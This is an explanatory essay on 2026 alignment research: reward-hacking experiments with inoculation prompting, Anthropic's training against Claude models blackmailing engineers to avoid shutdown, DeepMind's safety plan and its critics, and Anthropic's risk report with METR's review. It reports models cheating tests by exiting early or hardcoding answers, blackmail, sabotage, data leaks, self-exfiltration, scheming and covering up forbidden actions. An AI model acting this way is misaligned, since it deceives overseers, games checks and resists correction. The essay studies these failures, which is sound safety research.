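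It is hard to remove every opportunity to cheat, so MacDiarmid and colleagues instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not become misaligned more broadly. It was doing much the same thing for the same reward, but cheating no longer meant defying the people who had set the task.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Models that learned these tricks ended up using them almost every time, and their misalignment in other situations rose as the cheating began. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned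 to cheat. When the instructions described cheating as aligned behavior, the models cheated but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never cheated.

The remedy is not fully reliable. In 2026, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Anthropic researchers working on the method reported that longer training sometimes weakened the effect and that it can be hard to predict which instruction will work. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a cue for misbehavior, as could harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to what large developers do.

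Jose and Stastny also tried to change the meaning of cheating before reinforcement learning began. They trained Llama on about 56,000 AI-written documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even in debates and when other instructions pushed against this view. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined score, where higher is worse, four runs with the documents ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without them ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest of the nine scores only once in 126 times.

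The same technique worked when it did not have to override an existing association. Jose and Stastny wrote other documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that then learned to cheat adopted those views. They think documents can create a new association fairly predictably but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. They suspect their first set of documents strengthened that link. In both cases the model appeared to have absorbed the intended belief, so questioning it would not have revealed which training would backfire.

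### Advice, principles and stories

The most encouraging evidence comes from attempts to fix a known fault. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, but in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools. In this unfamiliar setting, it apparently fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

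The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterward, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
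| The same, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior alone taught the model surprisingly little. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them an extra instruction, for instance to value openness and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The advice examples were less like the tests. In these, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, with no tools and no threat to itself. They worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples but used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

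The difference was greater outside the tests. In separate automated audits, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behavior. Anthropic had trained a real product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like cases. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes the warning sign without doing much about the underlying problem.

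The result also depended on the last step of preparing the examples, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19% instead of about 1%. A developer who tried advice but skipped the rewriting might have concluded that the idea was useless.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave admirably. Together these cut the blackmail rate in one set of experiments from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was meant to teach harmlessness. The researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Jose and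 Stastny's result supports the same caution. They also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of similar early training often did not last through later training or carry over to more realistic tests.

People at Anthropic are still far from confident that good behavior generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is compatible with this, because it reports the methods that worked best after a long search, whereas Lindsey describes how such training often turns out.

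The search for remedies is becoming easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed and tested remedies for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best remedies also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, people already knew how to measure all ten faults, and the agents could check their progress against public tests, which they could not do for a fault that no one has thought to measure.

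### One set of examples, two sets of values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the developer's choice from the model's response unusually clearly. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese statements fit either set of values, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

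The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues tested models as a company's email assistant that learns it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or put an employee in danger. They wrote a set of principles about accepting replacement, partly drawn from Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and trained the models on documents about these principles before showing them examples of good conversations.

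| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Good conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then good conversations | 5% | 7% |

The percentages are rates of misaligned behavior. Training on both the documents and the conversations worked much better than training on either alone. But when Qwen3-32B was trained on a great many conversations that included reasoning, it did about as well without the documents as with them, so the documents may help less in the heavier training that large developers use.

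The wording of the principles also mattered. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2% when they instead explained the values behind the rules.

These results show why the claim "alignment generalizes easily" is ambiguous. It could mean that the first method a developer would naturally try will work, so success takes little skill. The blackmail tests count against this reading, since Anthropic's ordinary chat training did not carry over to them. The claim could also mean that some affordable method works. Developers don't choose whether such a method exists, but they benefit from it only if they look for it and recognize it.

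Recognizing a good training method depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method in ten generalizes well, that good methods always pass the developer's tests and that bad ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 methods, 10 good and 18 bad ones pass, so a passing method has a 36% chance of being good. If better tests let through 2% of the bad methods, the chance rises to about 85%. The share of good methods is the same in both cases, but the developer with better tests needs much less luck. Training on cases like the tests lowers the chance, because it helps bad methods pass.

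### Whether aligned AI must be human-like

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that no method like today's will be good enough. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. They say a far more capable system with such drives would take over and make a world humans would find worthless. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replied to this argument in a December 2025 talk.

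Carlsmith doubts that the drives will be so strange. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make it their goal. Language models do have such concepts, as Karnofsky had also noted, so training can attach their motives to them. Anthropic has proposed a related theory, the "persona selection model", to explain why training tends to produce AI systems that resemble people. Carlsmith sees emergent misalignment as an odd example of this, in which the model seems to infer what kind of person would write bad code.

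An AI that resembled people would not necessarily be safe. People resist being shut down or having their values changed, and a human-like system might object to treatment that safety requires. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that AI motives will be alien in important ways. He showed the audience an OpenAI model's private reasoning about whether to cheat, and much of it was barely intelligible.

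His main reply is that strange motives would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Image classifiers make errors no person would make, and someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus. But classifiers still work reasonably well on most new pictures. An AI with alien motives will behave oddly in some situations, but the pessimist must also show that it will behave oddly in the situations that matter, and that it will do so by seizing power.

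The standard required depends on what developers are trying to build. If an AI will rule the world and pursue its goals to the limit, a small error in its values could be ruinous. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely and allow people to correct them and shut them down, a property known as corrigibility. He knows of no good argument that slightly imperfect corrigibility would fail altogether.

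A member of the audience suggested that a system searching very hard for the best plan will consider strange options that never came up in training, where small differences in values could matter a great deal. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason for concern. He hoped that an AI could treat some actions as ruled out, as an honest person refuses to lie but doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world. Such a refusal only has to filter plans as they come up. But he accepted that a system that pursues some long-term result hard enough might search for a way around the prohibitions.

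### What past success is worth

Carlsmith also complained that some pessimists treat every failure of alignment as evidence but ignore the successes. His example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behavior alarmed many people. If Sydney was evidence that alignment is hard, then each later chatbot that behaved normally was evidence that it is easier.

Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of misbehaving conspicuously if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. One failure then doubles the odds that alignment is hard. Good behavior has a 60% chance if alignment is hard and an 80% chance if it is easy, so each well-behaved model multiplies those odds by three-quarters. Three well-behaved models would slightly more than cancel one failure like Sydney's if each counted as a separate trial, but models from the same company with similar training are not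 quite separate.

A pessimist can answer that hard alignment would look easy at this stage. A system with bad aims has little reason to reveal them before it can succeed, and if both views predict good behavior for now, that behavior favors neither. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Carlsmith responded that models were already getting close to being able to scheme, or hide their aims until they can act on them. Yet nobody had seen a model reason that its values were alien and that it should therefore take over. He said a theory that predicted such reasoning by now should lose some credit, but that the evidence might look different in six months.

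A year later the record is more mixed. Lindsey mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. By Carlsmith's rule, these incidents are evidence against easy alignment, even though they fall well short of a plan to take over.

### More capable systems

None of the models in these experiments could have taken over the world, so the experiments cannot show how training generalizes to a system that could. Most of them were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Kutasov and colleagues have seen improvements in every main Claude model since Opus 4.5, but they have no systematic evidence on how well their methods work as models become more capable. They also say that their audits cannot rule out situations where Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

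More experiments of the same kind would not entirely remove this doubt. Researchers learn how training generalizes by changing the training and watching what the model does, but if the model is scheming and trying to mislead them, its behavior in the experiment reveals little about its behavior elsewhere. Soares's comparison with evolution doesn't have this problem, since early humans were not pretending to care how many descendants they had. Carlsmith therefore thinks that developers must rule out scheming in some other way before they can rely on a science of generalization.

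Reading a model's written reasoning is one possible method, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly.

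Developers can still influence how far good behavior has to generalize. Carlsmith would like them to test a system thoroughly and then give it more freedom without making it more capable at the same time. He compares this to getting to know someone well before giving them a dangerous job, and not giving them a mind-altering drug on the first day. If a system's capabilities jump just as it gains the power to do serious harm, it could begin scheming then, and the earlier tests would be of little use.

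A questioner described a company in the middle of a race that invents a new kind of AI, one that works differently from language models, and within weeks plans to put a million copies in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that methods developed for language models might not work on the new AI. The company could find out more before handing over the research if it were willing to wait.

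## Google DeepMind's safety plan and its reliance on gradual progress

Carlsmith's advice to get to know a system before giving it more freedom works only if each system resembles the one before it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, openly relies on a similar condition in its safety plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

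The plan has two lines of defense against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, with a human as the judge. In case the training fails, developers also treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal. They limit what it can access, and a monitoring system that uses little compute checks its work and passes suspicious cases to a more capable system.

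### Five assumptions

All these measures are choices. Whether they are enough depends partly on how AI develops, and Shah and colleagues make five assumptions about that.

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building AI roughly as they do now, by applying more computing power and data to methods based on learning and search. They know of no competitive alternative. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, faster than mobile phone use grew at its peak. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective computing power roughly elevenfold each year. Shah and colleagues cite a study which found that supplies of electricity, chips and data could support a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the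 computing power of GPT-4's.

This assumption could fail in two ways. If progress stalled, much of the plan would become useless, but much of the danger would also disappear. If a new kind of AI replaced the present one, as Carlsmith's questioner imagined, Google DeepMind would have to rethink its approach from the start.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will not stop improving at human level. It has already passed that level in chess, where the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024 and the highest human rating ever was 2882. Chess programs are narrow, but AI has become more general over time. Shah and colleagues found no principled reason why progress would stop at human level, and they conclude that AI will eventually have to do most of the safety work itself.

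Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2023, the estimated date had moved to 2047. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they prefer safety measures that developers can quickly add to current methods. Theoretical research might give stronger guarantees, but it might not be ready in time.

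The other two assumptions are that AI may greatly accelerate its own development and that its general capabilities will still improve without large jumps, an idea called approximate continuity.

Only two of the five assumptions are favorable conditions that the plan needs: that the present approach continues and that progress is continuous. The other three are warnings, because the plan would be easier to carry out if AI stopped at human level, took decades to arrive or never sped up its own development.

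### What counts as a jump

Approximate continuity means that general capabilities make no large jumps when computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, as long as models don't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step, surprises are rare enough to deal with one by one, and each sudden improvement affects only a narrow ability.

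If progress is gradual, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. The methods need to work only for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, so Google DeepMind can put off some problems, including those of AI vastly more intelligent than people. It can also follow trends and prepare for particular dangers, for instance by strengthening the barriers around its models before they can copy themselves to outside computers.

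Researchers who searched the history of technology for sudden leaps found several worth more than a century of earlier progress, but such leaps were rare. One explanation is that people working hard on a large problem divide it into parts, and a breakthrough on one part leaves the others as bottlenecks.

AI models' average scores on broad collections of tests have been fairly predictable. One study predicted them to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power, though an error of that size could matter a great deal if danger begins at a particular score. Scores on individual tasks are less predictable. Most reported jumps were below 50 points, but Shah and colleagues found a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on math word problems. The two cases they describe both involved about a tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

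Some jumps in AI performance appear partly because the scoring makes steady improvement look sudden. If a task has ten steps and counts as solved only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Shah and colleagues admit that this is limited comfort, because people often care about whether the whole task gets done.

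Developers can't choose whether AI progress is gradual, but they can choose how large a step to take between models. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, computing power takes about 20 months to increase tenfold. A developer that trains and tests models of intermediate size during that increase needs less luck than one that makes the whole increase at once. It might still be surprised if users discover a technique that gives a model already on sale abilities the developer never tested.

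### Gradual in effort, fast in time

A takeoff is continuous if AI progress is gradual relative to the inputs to research. Shah and colleagues make no assumption about how quickly it happens in calendar time, because once AI does the research, progress can be gradual by that measure and still be fast.

A hypothetical developer has 500 researchers. Each generation of its AI takes 1,000 researcher-years to build and improves modestly on the last, but doubles the amount of research the company can do.

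| Generation | Research capacity, in human researchers | Time to build | Time for a fixed three-month safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 24 months | One-eighth of the building time |
| 2 | 1,000 | 12 months | One-quarter |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6 months | Half |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3 months | All of it |
| 5 | 8,000 | 6 weeks | Twice the building time |

Each generation of models takes the same research effort and brings the same modest gain, so progress doesn't jump relative to effort. But by the fifth generation, the developer could finish the next model with the previous one only half tested.

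Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety work too. If the test also became twice as fast with each generation, it would always take one-eighth of the building time. They expect AI to help safety research and other AI research about equally at first, since both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets, but they find the longer term hard to predict. Developers can choose how much AI labor goes to safety, but not whether safety research can speed up as much as other AI research.

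The example leaves out the fact that improvements get harder to find. Even with doubled capacity, progress would slow down if each generation took more than twice as much effort as the last, and it would speed up only if each took less than twice as much.

The economic model that Shah and colleagues use represents this with two numbers, λ and β. λ measures how much additional research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^γ, where γ = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates explosively when λ/β is above 1, because each improvement then speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find.

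The available estimates do not settle whether the ratio is above 1. For computer chess the estimate was 0.83 (standard error 0.15), so a true value slightly above 1 would not be surprising. In four other areas of software the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the need for experiments, which makes its growth estimates too high, and holds the number of chips fixed, which makes them too low.

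### AI-driven research in 2026

By 2026 developers had begun to measure how much of their research AI was doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June the ratio had been below one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI counted the hours its agents ran, not what they achieved.

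Success rates are more informative. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI gave the rate for March as 23%. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. In September, OpenAI wrote that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

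Anthropic graded its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded them. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

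More AI labor does not speed up research in proportion. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for agent use might suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The evaluation group METR later estimated that progress there had about doubled by October, but Globaia notes METR's warning that the public had to rely too heavily on its judgment.

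These figures compare one date with another, so they measure pace and do not test continuity. They are still relevant to the condition that inputs grow gradually. AI labor is an input to research, and at OpenAI it more than tripled relative to human labor between the end of May and mid-August. Progress could stay smooth per unit of effort while effort rose sharply. Approximate continuity would then hold, but developers would have little time to learn from each generation.

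Broad measures of capability come closer to testing continuity. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well several curves predict results not used to fit them, and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The speedup that came with reasoning models therefore does not seem to have brought a large jump in general capability. This modestly supports continuity, though Epoch AI plots its scores against time rather than research inputs.

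Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a jump in capabilities. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

Seven months is again a measure of pace. Judging whether Mythos broke with continuity also requires knowing what went into it. According to a commenter on Michael Dickens's *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), the model was much larger than its predecessors, so a jump in inputs may explain part of the jump in ability. Shah and colleagues would probably tolerate one surprise in one field, because they expect a system's weaker abilities in other fields to limit the harm from a narrow jump. That is less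 reassuring for hacking, where a model can do great damage even if it has not improved at anything else.

### Mowshowitz's objection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, praised DeepMind for stating its assumptions and accepted most of them, but called the assumption of continuity "scary as all hell". The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already looked like jumps to outsiders, and Mowshowitz expected more jumps once AI began to improve itself. He also complained that DeepMind had not made clear how large, frequent or general a jump would have to be to break the assumption.

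A commenter writing as one of the plan's authors replied under *On Google's Safety Plan*, a version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, that steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 count as continuous and that DeepMind intends its approach to handle larger ones. A new release may look abrupt to users even if its developers saw steady progress. Counting such steps as continuous makes the plan's assumption of gradual progress more likely to be true, but it also means the safeguards must handle even larger steps. The commenter accepted that continuous progress could be very fast and that the authors might be wrong about jumps.

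Mowshowitz also objected that even if capabilities grow smoothly, a system's behavior can change abruptly when a strategy that used to fail starts to work. Scheming would be the extreme case. Developers can correct only the problems they find in each generation, and a scheming system might show none until it expected to succeed.

Shah and colleagues consider such threshold effects the most convincing argument against continuity. They still expect these effects to matter little, because other technologies also have thresholds and have seldom progressed in jumps.

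Mowshowitz was willing to plan mainly for continuous progress, provided that DeepMind also prepared for a huge jump. Somebody would need the authority to raise the alarm, and the company would have to decide in advance how to respond, because time would be short and the pressure to carry on would be strong. DeepMind can choose to make these preparations without knowing whether a jump is likely.

### Eight conditions at once

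Dickens considers DeepMind's plan the best that any leading AI company had published when he first drafted his essay, shortly after April 2025. He objects that it depends on too many things going right. He lists eight conditions and says there are more. The table sorts them from the point of view of DeepMind's safety researchers.

| Condition | Fact or choice |
|---|---|
| Capabilities grow fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps | Mostly fact |
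| Enough time remains to develop safeguards after stronger capabilities appear | Both: how hard the research is, and how fast developers go |
| Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous | Both: effort helps but may not be enough |
| Tests bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them | Both: the quality of the tests, and how well a model can hide |
| The AI that helps with alignment is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it need not be aligned | Mostly fact |
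| Google uses enough of its computing power to speed up alignment research in particular | Choice by Google's leaders |
| AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not threaten human existence | Mostly fact |
| AI can solve alignment before it is far more intelligent than people | Fact |

If the conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance, each condition would need a chance of about 98.7%. So a plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even though each step will probably work.

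The 90% is only an illustration, and some conditions look weaker than others. The one about computing power depends on a company resisting more profitable uses of it, and outsiders may be unable to check whether the company does. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's essay suspected that a company would ignore or amend its published safety plan if the plan got in the way.

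Companies can also partly choose how much time they have, but slowing down one model doesn't necessarily slow down a company. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

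### Linked conditions and a second line of defense

Dickens's conditions are probably not independent, because smooth progress would also leave more time for safeguards and make dangerous capabilities easier to recognize. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a gradual world, in which each condition holds with probability 98%, and a 20% chance of an abrupt one, in which each holds with probability 58%. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold rises from 43% to 68%. Almost all of that 68% comes from the gradual world, so the plan has better odds but depends even more on progress being gradual.

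Meeting one condition could also make another less likely to hold. AI that is very good at research might be better able to solve alignment, but it might also shorten the time available. If each of eight conditions has a 90% chance, the chance that all hold can be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together.

The failure of one condition doesn't have to be fatal either, since the second line of defense may hold even if training fails. If each line had a 70% chance of success and their failures were independent, at least one would work 91% of the time. Dickens recognizes that the two lines give the plan some breadth.

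The two lines of defense serve different purposes, however. Shah and colleagues expect aligned AI systems to help align their successors better than people could, which they call bootstrapping. They say this requires training an aligned model, because such a model would do its best at the task. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm without making it do good research, and people might not notice if it sabotaged research that was hard to verify. Containment could therefore protect people for a while, but it would not provide the trustworthy help the plan needs to align later, more capable systems.

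A company can also change its plan when a condition fails. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect to revise it. Revising the plan helps only if the company notices the failure in time, which continuity is supposed to make possible. Continuity therefore matters more than most of the other conditions, because while it holds, developers have a chance to fix the others.

### Plans with several routes

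Dickens wants companies to write "breadth-first" plans, in which different measures work under different conditions. One measure might work if A is true, another if A is false but B is true, and another if both are false but C is true. The plan succeeds if any of the three conditions holds. Three independent measures with a 43% chance each would give an 82% chance that at least one worked. But if all of them relied on the same condition, such as continuity, and it had a 90% chance of holding, adding more measures could not raise the total above 90%.

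Dickens's best example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that examines four scenarios and what success would require in each. He reads it as support for preparing to halt AI development, because that strategy depends on the fewest conditions. A halt would depend less on smooth technical progress and more on governments' choices.

Some routes conflict with each other. For example, a company that stops developing more capable AI cannot use that AI to speed up its safety research. A commenter on Dickens's essay suggested writing stories about well-behaved AI for models to learn from, which would take few resources and not interfere with anything else. The commenter doubted that this would have a large effect by itself, though training on such stories helped in Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

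Dickens also wants governments to require companies to have separate plans for different takeoff speeds. DeepMind would then have to say what it would do if AI began to improve faster than its researchers could test it, even with AI's help.

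## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and the safety of weak systems

Google DeepMind's plan lets developers correct their methods between generations of AI, but only if no generation does irreparable harm first. It therefore helps that early systems have done no great harm. No AI has yet caused a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that explains, among other things, why the company did not expect its own models to cause such a catastrophe.

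### What Anthropic claimed

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report came out on August 14 and covers the period to July 15. Anthropic's most capable models at that date were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. The company asked what such a model might do with its access inside an organization, and listed eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model might falsify safety research results, or copy itself to outside computers and keep running there.

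Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Bowman, Wagner, Karnofsky and colleagues (2025) had judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and in June, when Anthropic (2026) published its technical description of Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

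The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. The table gives the judgments in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

| Kind of misalignment | How much to expect | Would Anthropic stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known from past behavior | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

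Anthropic accepts that its models have known faults, but thinks they amount to trying too hard to complete a task. It considers severe misalignment across most situations very unlikely because earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed none, and because models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned were easy to recognize. Misalignment limited to certain situations is harder to rule out, so the company also relies on the models' weakness, since a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and current models are not capable enough. Anthropic also expects that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause one, that many of these would happen where the company monitors its models, and that staff would notice at least one and respond.

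Nearly all of this depends on the first of the report's eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat the company's oversight on purpose. The absence of any visible plot is good evidence that there is none only if a model couldn't hide one. Anthropic acknowledges that models might be better at hiding, or recognize tests more often, than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Such a sudden change would also violate DeepMind's assumption of continuity.

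So Anthropic's case relies on the models being too weak both to cause a catastrophe and to deceive the people who check their aims. Much of the evidence about alignment depends on the second weakness, so a model that was better at acting covertly would undermine that evidence even if its aims were the same.

### METR's review

METR tentatively agreed with the rating but weighed the reasons differently. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they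 also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument was good enough but could not look for the missing evidence themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

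The agreement that risk was low is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If alignment training were the main reason, the next model might be low-risk for the same reason. Limited capability is less reassuring because Anthropic spends most of its effort making its models more capable. The July models may already have been too capable for this reason to hold as strongly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review for which Anthropic shared a great deal of private data, agrees that catastrophic risk from these models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

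### Three explanations of a harmless record

An AI system may have done no great harm because it is unable to, because something stopped it, or because it has not tried. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly treats means, opportunity and motive separately. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and each involves a different mix of facts and choices.

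| Explanation | Fact | Choice | As capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot do great harm | What a given amount of training can achieve | How capable a model to build | Lapses |
| Something stops it | How well a safeguard holds against a given model | Which safeguards to use, and whether to check that they work | Weakens unless safeguards improve too |
| It does not try | What aims a given training method produces | Which training method to use | May last, but nobody can be sure |

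A model's inability to do harm is largely its developer's choice, because the developer could decline to build a stronger one. A company racing its competitors may not feel that it has this choice. For everyone outside the company, the model's weakness is good luck, and it may not last.

People can be wrong about whether safeguards are on, even though safeguards seem to be the explanation most under human control. Constantin describes a case from the same risk report that concerns misuse by people rather than misaligned AI. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records that would have revealed the problem. When Anthropic later searched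 the conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of them came from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. The filters therefore do not explain why those eleven months passed without a known disaster.

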